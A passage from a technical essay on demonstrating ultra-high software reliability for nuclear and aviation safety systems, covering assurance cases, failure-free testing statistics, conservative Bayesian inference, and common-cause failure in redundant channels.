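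The natural reply is that a flawed argument does not mean a failing system. An engineer may have cited the test report for last year's version, and this year's version may be perfectly good. The aviation record supports the reply. Some certified aircraft have surely flown with undiscovered mistakes in their safety arguments, and the record includes their flights, so it measures the whole sum, flawed cases and all. It is consistent with software failures in the region of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which means that most of those mistakes cannot have mattered much. (The safety argument for the 737 MAX had a mistake that did matter.)

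This reply needs evidence that does not depend on the argument, such as years of service or a separate safeguard. Aviation has that evidence for 10⁻⁹. Nobody could have a comparable record for an existential risk, so a claim of 10⁻¹² would have to rest almost entirely on the argument.

Some arguments can justify more confidence than others. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the unfounded fear that a civil reactor might explode like a nuclear bomb. One could calculate that a melting core is very unlikely to form an explosive arrangement, but it is much more convincing to show that the core does not contain enough fissile material to form one. Similarly, Bloomfield and colleagues note that an expert might reasonably give some credence to a pfd of exactly zero and almost none to a pfd of 10⁻¹⁰. A proof might support a pfd of zero, whereas 10⁻¹⁰ means that the system has faults but they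 almost never cause a failure.

### How an assurance case carries confidence

An assurance case sets out the reasoning so that other people can challenge it. Its top claim might be that the pfd is below 10⁻³. An argument breaks this claim into smaller and smaller claims until each rests on evidence, such as a test report. Confidence in the top claim depends on confidence in the smaller claims, and ultimately on the evidence.

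Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter version of the method, requires each step to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. In their 2020 paper they build a case from a report that a program has passed N tests. Almost any program will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures in between, so they change the claim to N successive demands without a failure, and no failures at any other time. The case also needs claims that the testers ran the right software and could tell a correct response from a wrong one. If the evidence for this last claim is that the checking method worked on the previous version of the system, it doesn't show that the method works for requirements that have changed since then.

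Evidence supports a claim more strongly when it would be less likely if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) illustrate this with invented figures in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. A correct system passes a set of tests 98.5% of the time, and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time. After a pass, confidence that the system is correct is 99.5%, but their figures imply that it was already 98.5% before the tests, so the tests raised it by only one percentage point.

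Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a case. Every defeater must be refuted, removed by changing the system or the case, or accepted openly as a small remaining risk. Ten minor warnings from an analysis tool might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. The finished case should be indefeasible, meaning that no known doubt or credible new information would overturn it.

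This demand is made because high confidence in the rest of a case cannot make up for a known gap, such as the possibility that the testers ran the wrong version of the program. People building a case for a system also tend to notice what supports it, and having to search for defeaters counteracts that habit. A verdict judged indefeasible may still be wrong, because the people who decide that no credible information could change it can only consider the possibilities that occur to them.

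### One probability for a whole case

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend combining the confidence in each claim of a case into one figure for the top claim, either by multiplying the confidences or, more cautiously, by adding up the doubts. With twenty claims at 95% each, multiplying gives 36% confidence in the top claim and adding the doubts gives zero. A team that divides its argument more finely gets a lower score, and in 2025 they withdrew the recommendation for general use.

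The right formula depends on how the claims are related. Barrett and colleagues, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), considered a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of attack (48% confidence), revise the safety case (81%) and take the system offline (56%). Each step depends on the one before, so multiplication is correct, and the result is 22%. If several claims independently remove doubts about the same conclusion, one multiplies the doubts instead. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with three claims held at 90%, 85% and 80% confidence. Adding the doubts gives 55% confidence in the conclusion, while multiplying them gives 99.7%.

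Graydon and Holloway tested 12 published methods by altering their inventors' own examples, and every method could produce implausible results. In one example, when they cut confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that they would reject such a case as unsound before calculating anything. That handles obvious gaps, but it helps less with a claim that is barely accepted as true, because averaging it with many stronger claims can still hide its weakness.

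A single figure can also look more precise than it is. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Verbal estimates can be misleading too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. Counting doubts instead of estimating probabilities does not solve the problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes *Baconian probability*, which records 18 resolved doubts out of 20 as 18|20, whether the other two are trivial or fatal.

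Bloomfield and Rushby now use numbers mainly to compare arguments and find weak places in a case, after checking its logic and dealing with the defeaters. That seems sensible, but it does not provide the confidence that the worst-case formula requires. An assessor who is 95% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻³ can guarantee only a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻², and argument alone can rarely justify raising that confidence to 99.9%. Evidence that bears directly on the pfd, above all a long run of tests without failures, can rule out much of the high tail of the pfd distribution.

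## What testing without failures can show

Suppose a protection system correctly handles all of 1,000 test demands drawn at random from its operational profile. A system with a pfd of 10⁻² would pass this test only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the testers can practically rule out a pfd that high. But a system with a pfd of 10⁻³ would pass 37% of the time, so they cannot yet claim that the pfd is below 10⁻³.

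### The number of demands

If demands are independent, a system with pfd p gets through n of them without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence c that the pfd is below p, the testers need a run so long that a system with a pfd of p or worse would have at most a 1 − c chance of getting through it. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − c and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

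Testers need 4,603 demands without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is at most 10⁻³. For 10⁻⁴ they need about 46,050. When the bound p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so they need about 3/p demands for 95% confidence, 4.6/p for 99% and 6.9/p for 99.9%. A bound ten times stricter takes about ten times as many tests, but raising confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes only about 50% more.

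High confidence seems easier to reach here than in the previous section because the two sections use the word differently. As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, classical confidence limits how often bad software would pass the tests. It is not a degree of belief that this particular software is good. To get a degree of belief, an assessor needs a prior, a probability distribution describing what they believed about the pfd before the tests. With a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 99% belief in a pfd below 10⁻³ takes 4,602 demands, one fewer than the classical answer. But few assessors would hold that prior, because it gives a 99.9% probability to a pfd worse than 10⁻³ before testing starts.

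The system also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. With a pfd of 10⁻⁴, it has only a 63% chance of completing 4,603 demands without a failure. For a 95% chance, its pfd has to be about 10⁻⁵, about a hundredth of the 10⁻³ the testers want to establish.

Testers who allow for one failure need about 6,640 demands for 99% confidence that the pfd is no higher than 10⁻³. They have to choose this plan before they start. If they instead intend to stop at 4,603 demands if they see no failures, and to continue to 6,640 if they see one, a system with a pfd of 10⁻³ has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

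These numbers are manageable for a protection system. If a simulated demand takes a minute, 4,603 demands take just over three days and 46,050 take 32 days, although that many real demands might take centuries to arise in the plant. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends such tests for validating a system's software at SIL 4, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

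### A billion hours of testing

By the same reasoning, a system in continuous use must run for 4.6 × 10⁹ hours (about 526,000 years) without failure to give 99% confidence that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a much weaker standard and still get an impossible figure. Their rule is that n hours without failure, and no other information, give about even odds of another n. The rule follows from the uniform prior, and is easiest to derive for demands. The chance of n demands without failure is the average of (1 − x)ⁿ over all pfds x from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + N without failure is 1/(n + N + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of N more successes after n:

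(n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

This is just over one half when N equals n, and about 9% when N is 10n. So a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers with one copy would wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

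Reliability growth models instead extrapolate from the improvement seen as faults are removed during testing. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the mission requirement is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet this requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other five programs would also have needed tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

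Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same difficulty in the debugging of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. The rest take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that better models would not solve this, because the record of failures contains too little information about very rare failures.

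Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for their requirement. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second in operation. It does help with protection systems, but not when the required pfd is extremely low. The proposed UK EPR, a nuclear reactor, needed a protection system with a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁹. At a minute per demand, simulating enough demands for 99% confidence in that figure would take almost 8,800 years.

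That requirement comes from Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper. They object to readers who attribute to them a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and cheaper computers have moved it. But as the number of simulated tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator and the method of judging results are correct.

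Littlewood and Strigini also disagree with two groups who drew conclusions from the infeasibility results. Some engineers want to give up failure probabilities for software altogether. Others argue that regulators are right to certify software by the process that produced it, since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ by testing. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between certification methods means asking which one leaves less chance of an accident, which is still a question about probability even if no numbers are given.

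### Conditions on the tests

The formula for n holds only if the tests meet four conditions.

The first is that testers draw demands from the correct operational profile. The program from the first section fails on one in 10,000 slow demands and one in 100 fast ones. If a tenth of real demands are fast, its pfd is 1.1 × 10⁻³, so it should fail a test for a pfd of 10⁻³. Under the correct profile, it would handle 4,603 demands without failure only 0.7% of the time. If the testers leave out the fast demands, it would do so 63% of the time. Choosing inputs haphazardly does not prevent this mistake.

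Testers also need a reliable way to judge each result, called a test oracle. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, a run that seemed to establish 10⁻³ establishes only 2 × 10⁻³. If it always misses the same kind of failure, perhaps because its designers misread the same requirement as the programmers, no number of extra tests will reveal the fault.

The system must also stay unchanged. When a test exposes a fault, the programmers usually repair it, and the repaired program is a new one. Restarting the count from zero discards evidence that the team makes mistakes. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair made no difference. Even this is not the worst case, because a bad repair can make the program worse. A program's behaviour can also change without anyone editing the code. If a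 timer overflows after 50 days of continuous running, testers who restart the program every morning will never see the failure. A component that keeps learning in service is designed to change, so it does not meet the condition that the system stay unchanged.

The fourth condition is that the tests are independent, so the result of one does not affect the chance of failure on the next. This assumption is reasonable for a protection system that resets between rare demands, but assessors can seldom be certain that it holds.

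### When tests may be correlated

Salako and Zhao studied what happens when an assessor slightly doubts that the tests are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the pfd and the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If a failure is always followed by another, every test repeats the result of the first. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

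Salako and Zhao considered three assessors who were initially 60%, 63% and 83% confident of a pfd below 10⁻⁴. Each gave a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests, in which successes and failures each cluster. As the number of tests without failures grew, the assessors' guaranteed confidence at first rose almost as fast as if the tests were independent, then peaked and fell towards zero.

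A system with any pfd above zero, however small, is unlikely to pass an endless series of independent tests. But if the test results are perfectly correlated, a long run of successes is as likely as a short one. The assessors cannot say which systems would have correlated tests, so in the worst case they are the systems with a pfd just above the bound. As the run grows, it becomes more probable, relative to the other explanations, that the system being tested is one of these.

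After a million successes, a tester might reasonably suspect that the oracle is missing failures or that the generator produces only easy demands, although it would be odd to trust the system less than after a thousand successes. Salako and Zhao give both problems as possible causes of correlated successes. The practical response is to investigate them, for example by planting a known fault and checking that the tests find it.

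How much doubt about test independence weakens a claim depends on whether the system could be free of faults. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a system that must contain faults but passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the assessor can claim a pfd below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence. If the assessor doubts their independence, the bound can rise to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. If the system might be free of faults, successes no longer reduce confidence in the long run, because a perfect system would also pass every test. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 5% probability of positive correlation, confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁴ levels off at about 93%.

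A few failures during testing can help an assessor gain confidence in a system. If test results were perfectly correlated, they would all be the same, so one failure among many successes rules this out. Confidence can then approach certainty, provided the assessor had good enough reasons to trust the system beforehand. However, this takes many more tests, and any failure is also evidence of a higher probability of failure on demand (pfd).

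### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testing alone supports only modest claims, so assessors who need stronger ones must also use what they know about how the software was built. Expressing that knowledge as a full prior distribution would require a probability for every possible pfd, which nobody can justify. In 2011 Peter Bishop and four colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend and makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything else.

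In the simplest version, the assessor specifies only a probability m that the software contains no faults, which would make its pfd exactly zero. Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice can support this kind of belief. Engineers use reviews and proofs to remove faults or show that there are none, but these methods provide little evidence about how often a remaining fault would cause a failure.

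With probability 1 − m, the software does have faults, and its pfd is some unknown q. After n demands without failure, Bayes' rule gives the chance of N more:

[m + (1 − m)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᴺ] / [m + (1 − m)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The numerator is the probability, before any tests, of surviving all n + N demands, and the denominator is the probability of surviving the first n. We then find the q that minimizes this ratio. The worst q is intermediate, because software with a large q would probably have failed during the tests, and software with a tiny q will probably survive the future demands too. Spreading the probability 1 − m over several values of q cannot make the result lower than putting it all on the worst one.

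If m = 0.95 and N = 10n, the worst q is about 0.24/n, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ after 1,000 tests. Software with that pfd has a 78% chance of passing the tests but only a 9% chance of handling the next 10,000 demands without failure. With this q, the formula gives at least a 96.4% chance that the next 10,000 demands produce no failures. The table gives results for other cases and compares them with those from the uniform prior.

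| Future demands | m = 0.95 | m = 0.5 | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many as the tests | 99.8% | 97.4% | 91% |
| As many as the tests | 98.7% | 82.8% | 50% |
| Ten times as many | 96.4% | 59.6% | 9% |
| No limit | 95% | 50% | 0% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the 96.4% case to claim that a well-assured system that has run for n hours is likely to run for another 10n. The claim is correct, but the last row shows that most of the 96.4% comes from confidence held before testing. Someone who is 95% confident that software has no faults is already at least 95% confident that it will never fail, and the tests add 1.4 percentage points. With m = 0.5, the same tests leave a 40% chance of failure in the worst case.

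The tests have a much larger effect on the probability of failure on the next demand. In the previous section, 5% doubt meant a worst-case failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻². After 1,000 successful tests, the assessor with m = 0.95 can lower this to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, because software that fails often would have failed during the tests. With m = 0.5, the figure is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴.

The result therefore depends on whether the assessor can justify m, which may be possible for a small program that does one simple thing, but not for one as complex as Sizewell B's primary system.

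Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extended the method to any number of beliefs about ranges of the pfd and to tests in which some demands fail. They derived an explicit solution for the worst case, whereas earlier papers had solved special cases one at a time.

Their results show that, in the simple version above, one failure reduces the guarantee to zero, however many successes surround it. The failure proves that the software has a fault, and the assessor had no belief about faulty software that would rule out a pfd close to 1. To regain a guarantee, the assessor needs a further belief, justified before the tests, that the software is probably very reliable even if it is imperfect. Suppose the best such belief gives some probability to a pfd between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. After a failure, further testing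 can bring the guaranteed chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands close to 90.5%, but no higher.

Salako and Muhammad also calculated how many more tests a cautious assessor needs. An assessor with a uniform prior who wants a 99% chance that the system will handle the next 46 demands without failure needs 4,602 successful tests. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of the pfd and assumed the worst case within each range. This raised the requirement to between about 39,000 and 47,000 tests, depending on where they divided the ranges. If one test fails, the requirement rises from 9,229 tests to between about 52,000 and 63,000. So an assessor who cannot defend the details of a prior may have to run roughly ten times as many tests when none fail.

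### Bootstrapping

A fleet may need to run for 10⁹ hours over its life, but only a few systems will be in service in the first year. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest claiming only what that year requires. If the fleet will run for 10⁵ hours in the year, and the assessors are 95% confident that the software has no faults, 10⁴ hours of tests without failure give at least a 96.4% probability that the year will also pass without failure. Ten copies running in parallel can complete these tests in six weeks. A year without failures then supports a larger claim for the next period, and so on, in a process called bootstrapping.

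Each stage multiplies the failure-free record by 11, so five stages extend it from 10⁴ hours to more than 10⁹. Each stage has the same guarantee of at most a 3.6% chance of any failure, but in later stages that guarantee covers many more hours.

| Stage | Record at the start (hours) | Hours in the stage | Worst-case average failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
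| 3 | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

If the software has no faults, it will never fail, so the chance of a failure at any point in the five stages is at most 5%. Adding 3.6% for each stage would wrongly give 18%.

Philip Koopman, an engineer known for his work on the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised bootstrapping. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he objects to it when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when the assessors have justified prior confidence. Prior confidence matters because without it, as with a uniform prior, a system has only about an even chance of doubling its failure-free record, and its first users are in effect testing it.

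He also points out that early users bear more risk, which Bloomfield and Rushby concede. They reply that this is ethical because the risk is tolerable from the beginning and falls as experience accumulates, in line with the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. But the arithmetic does not show that the initial risk is tolerable. In the first stage of the table, the assessors can guarantee only that the failure rate is at most 360 times the limit for a catastrophic condition on an airliner. The true rate may well be far lower, or zero, but someone has to decide whether the people on board should rely on that. Littlewood and Strigini say that the decision to accept a laxer requirement early in a system's life is social and political, and that nobody should disguise it by overstating the technical evidence.

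Aviation's other safeguards also make the early period safer, because the first failure is more likely to lead to investigation and repair than to a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps flying after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect.

Bootstrapping also depends on future operation resembling past operation. If a manufacturer updates the software every month, or sells it to customers who use it differently, the record comes from an older program or a different operational profile. The assessors then have to show why the earlier operating hours are still relevant, or start again with a shorter record and a smaller fleet.

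## Combining the failure probabilities of several channels

To trip a reactor, sensors have to detect the problem, a logic unit has to request the trip, and breakers have to cut the power that holds the control rods out of the core. These parts are in series, meaning that the trip fails if any one of them fails. Suppose the sensors have a pfd of 10⁻³, the logic unit 10⁻⁴ and the breakers 4 × 10⁻⁴. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails on a demand is

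1 − (1 − 10⁻³)(1 − 10⁻⁴)(1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻³

The trip's pfd is almost exactly the sum of the pfds of its three parts. Adding is safe even if the parts do not fail independently. When two parts fail on the same demand, the trip fails only once, so its pfd cannot exceed the sum. Multiplying the pfds of redundant channels is riskier, because the product can be far too low if the channels do not fail independently.

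### One-out-of-two and two-out-of-three

If the two channels from the first section, each with a pfd of 10⁻³, fail independently, the pair has a pfd of 10⁻⁶. Many plants instead use three channels and act when at least two of them request it. This two-out-of-three system fails when two or more channels fail. Three different pairs could fail, each with probability p², so

pfd = 3p² − 2p³

The last term corrects for counting a failure of all three channels three times. For p = 10⁻³ the failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, three times that of the one-out-of-two system despite the extra channel.

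Designers accept this because a one-out-of-two system trips whenever either channel raises a false alarm. Suppose each channel raises a false alarm in a given week with probability 10⁻³, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Fails on a demand | Trips falsely in a week |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| One-out-of-two | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Two-out-of-two | 2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Two-out-of-three | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

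(The figures in the last column are pessimistic because they count two false alarms in the same week as simultaneous.) The one-out-of-two system shuts down a healthy plant about once in ten years, and the two-out-of-three system about once in 6,400 years. False trips can be dangerous as well as expensive. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), treats them as events that may start an accident.

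### What holds without independence

Whether or not the channels are independent,

pfd of the pair = pfd of A × probability that B fails, given that A has failed

In a million demands, each channel with a pfd of 10⁻³ fails on about a thousand. If these are all different demands, the pair never fails. If they are the same thousand, the pair fails on all of them and the second channel is useless. The pfd of the pair can therefore lie anywhere between zero and the smaller of the two channel pfds, and knowing the channel pfds does not narrow this range. (The lower limit rises above zero only for very poor channels. Two with pfds of 0.7 and 0.6 must fail together on at least 30% of demands.)

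A two-out-of-three system can fail more often than a single channel. Suppose A and B fail together on 500 of the million demands, B and C on another 500, and A and C on another 500. Each channel still fails on a thousand demands, but the system fails on 1,500.

Very little dependence is enough to spoil the product. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of two channels with the same pfd p, the pair has a pfd of

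p² + ρp(1 − p)

If channels A and B each have a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ and fail independently, the probability that both fail on the same demand is 10⁻⁶. A correlation of only 0.001 between their failures doubles this to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 10⁻⁴. Engineers would have to observe several thousand failures of A to distinguish independence from a correlation of 0.001, because B would also fail on about one in a thousand of those demands if the channels were independent and about two in a thousand if they were correlated.

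### Averages and proof tests

Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities can mislead even when hardware channels fail independently. Suppose a channel develops hidden defects at a rate of r per hour, and technicians test it every T hours and immediately repair any defects they find. The probability that the channel is not working at time t after a test is about rt, which averages rT/2 over the interval between tests.

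If the technicians test both channels of a pair at the same time, the chance that both are out of action at time t is (rt)². The average of this over the interval is

(rT)²/3

Multiplying the two averages gives (rT)²/4, but the true figure is a third higher because both channels have gone the same time since their last test, and both are most likely to be broken late in the interval. For a pair of the components from the first section, which technicians test every six months, the product is 8.8 × 10⁻⁶, but the correct average is 1.17 × 10⁻⁵.

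Brissaud and Oliveira therefore warn analysts to combine the probabilities at each moment first and average afterwards. The error from averaging first grows with the number of channels. For a system that fails only if all its channels fail, the correct figure is twice the product of the channels' average probabilities with three channels and 3.2 times that product with four. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) develops general formulas that correct for testing all channels at once, because its authors could find no source that collected them.

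Technicians can reverse the effect by testing channel B halfway between the tests of channel A. When one channel has gone a long time without a test, the other has been tested more recently, so the average for the pair falls to 5(rT)²/24, a sixth below the product.

### The beta-factor model

These corrections are small compared with the effect of a flood that disables both channels, or a technician who miscalibrates both on the same afternoon. Engineers usually allow for such common-cause failures with a single number, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that also affect the other channels. The rest of its failures are independent. For a one-out-of-two system whose channels each have a pfd of p,

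pfd ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The table gives the results for p = 10⁻³.

| β | Shared failures | Independent failures | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |

When two channels share 10% of their failures, the pair's probability of failure is about a hundred times the product of the channels' individual probabilities. It is still ten times lower than that of one channel, so the second channel is worth having. But making each channel ten times less likely to fail reduces the pair's probability of failure only tenfold, rather than the hundredfold expected if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel that can also trip the reactor by itself reduces the probability of failure by less than 1%.

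The formula treats shared failures as if they came from one extra part in series with the pair, and sometimes the system does contain such a part. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which they attribute to a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. That software had no diverse backup, although the aircraft's flight controls use diversity elsewhere. If two channels rely on the same processed data, an error in the data can make both fail, no matter how different the channels are otherwise.

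With more than two channels, the simple model becomes less realistic because it assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. A fire might destroy two of three cabinets, which would disable a two-out-of-three system but not one in which any single channel can act. IGEM, the Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers, notes that the basic model is for simple one-out-of-two redundancy.

### Where beta comes from

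Analysts rarely measure β for the system they are assessing. IEC 61508 provides a checklist that awards points for precautions such as physically separating the channels. The score converts to a β of about 1% to 10% for sensors and valves, and about half that for logic units. Brissaud and Oliveira's worked cases use a β of 2% or 5% for defects that automatic diagnostics detect, and 5% or 10% for those the diagnostics miss.

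The choice of β affects the result more than almost anything else in the calculation. For the pair of components with six-monthly tests, a β of 5% raises the average pfd from 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, of which shared failures make up more than 90%. Staggering the tests then makes little difference, unless it also prevents mistakes that affect both components.

Data to check the choice of β accumulate slowly. At 1.35 hidden defects per million hours, a hundred of these components would take about 34 years to produce 40 defects. If two of the 40 were shared, the best estimate of β would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 17%. Pooling records from many plants narrows the interval but mixes sites with different layouts and maintenance. A β of 5% is therefore reasonable as a warning against simply multiplying the channels' failure probabilities, but the difference between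 3% and 5% means little.

Under ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a combined pfd between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ should rest on at least two redundant means of performing the function, with a vulnerability to common-cause failure that is small relative to the claim. Two channels at 10⁻³ with a β of 10% would not support a claim of 10⁻⁴, because common-cause failures alone would contribute 10⁻⁴.

### Beta for software

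Hardware channels mostly fail at different times, so it makes sense to estimate the fraction of failures they share, β. Two copies of the same program contain the same faults. ONR points out that they may also receive the same inputs, so simple redundancy improves reliability only to a limited extent, and the improvement is hard to prove. If the inputs and stored variables are identical, β is 100% for software faults.

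Different programs might do better, but there is little reason to expect a β from valves or relays to apply to them. A hardware β summarizes many breakdowns of similar equipment. The overlap between two programs' failures depends on their particular faults, and programmers normally remove the faults they find, so the records don't yield a stable β. Programs written separately also tend to fail on the same difficult demands. Even a crude software β of 10% is more cautious than assuming independence, but it is dangerous to use a low value from a hardware checklist to support a strong claim.

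American nuclear plants face this problem as they replace analog controls with digital ones. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, propose a method for estimating the probability of shared software failures, and have applied its hazard analysis to a reactor trip system with four redundant divisions. To see how much depends on the assumptions, suppose that such a system trips when any two of its four divisions request it, and that the software in each division has a pfd of 10⁻⁴. (These figures are invented.)

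| Assumption about the software | pfd of the system |
|---|---|
| The divisions fail independently | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 5% of failures affect all divisions | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All failures affect all divisions | 10⁻⁴ |
| The software is certain to fail | 1 |

The last row resembles a procedure the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, published in 2021. Analysts assume a shared software fault has disabled the whole system and calculate how much this would increase the plant's risk. They use the result to decide how much risk reduction the software needs, so the 1 is a deliberate worst case, not an estimate.

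Bao and colleagues object that this worst case may hide safety gained by switching to digital systems. They add that owners may pay for diversity to guard against shared failures that have little effect on the plant's overall risk. They calculate that the probability of system failure from shared software faults is quite low.

However, they acknowledge that no consensus method exists for modelling the reliability of software in nuclear plants. Where data are scarce, their method relies partly on human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes. The resulting estimates can help designers compare two layouts or find the shared failures that matter most. But these estimates are a weaker basis for claiming that a particular system has a pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁶, since another defensible method might give a very different figure.

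### Claim limits

British nuclear inspectors deal with this uncertainty by limiting how low a failure probability they will accept, even if the calculation gives a lower one. In its Safety Assessment Principles, ONR (2014) advises that claims for common-cause failure in simple systems should in general be no lower than 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands. Complex or novel systems may need a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³. For any single computer-based safety system, ONR's guide puts the lowest justifiable claim at 10⁻⁴.

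The combined figure claimed for the two channels at 10⁻³ could therefore be no lower than 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁴ if they formed a single computer-based system. ONR expects 95–99% confidence in these figures. The separate analysis of whole-plant risk normally uses best estimates, and inspectors may sometimes accept a figure below 10⁻⁴ in that analysis.

ONR describes 10⁻⁵ as its judgement of the best limit that current data and methods could reasonably support. One can get a similar number from the worst-case reasoning in the section on confidence. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the two channels fail independently, and assumes complete overlap if they do not. The pfd of the pair is then

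0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

With 10% doubt about independence, the combined probability of failure on demand is about 10⁻⁴. This suggests that ONR's limits are reasonable for channels of this quality, although ONR did not derive them this way. A claim of 10⁻⁶ would require almost complete certainty that the channels are independent.

One objection to the limits is that they do not distinguish good designs from excellent ones. A team that reduces β far enough to bring its calculated pfd below 10⁻⁵ gets no further credit, although British law still requires it to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Some teams may also treat the limit as a figure they are entitled to claim. ONR guards against this by requiring evidence for every claim about common-cause failure, including claims of probabilities well above the limit.

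A stronger objection to a fixed limit is that large-scale testing has become more practical. Testers can run both channels together and count only the demands on which the pair fails, so they need not assume that the channels are independent. For 99% confidence that the pair's probability of failure on demand is no higher than 10⁻⁵, they need about 460,000 demands without a failure. At a minute each, ten simulators could run them in about a month. Under a fixed limit this evidence would not count, although doubts about the simulator and the test oracle would remain. ONR does not rule out lower figures in exceptional circumstances, if good data and advances in analysis strongly support them.

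### Combining whole systems

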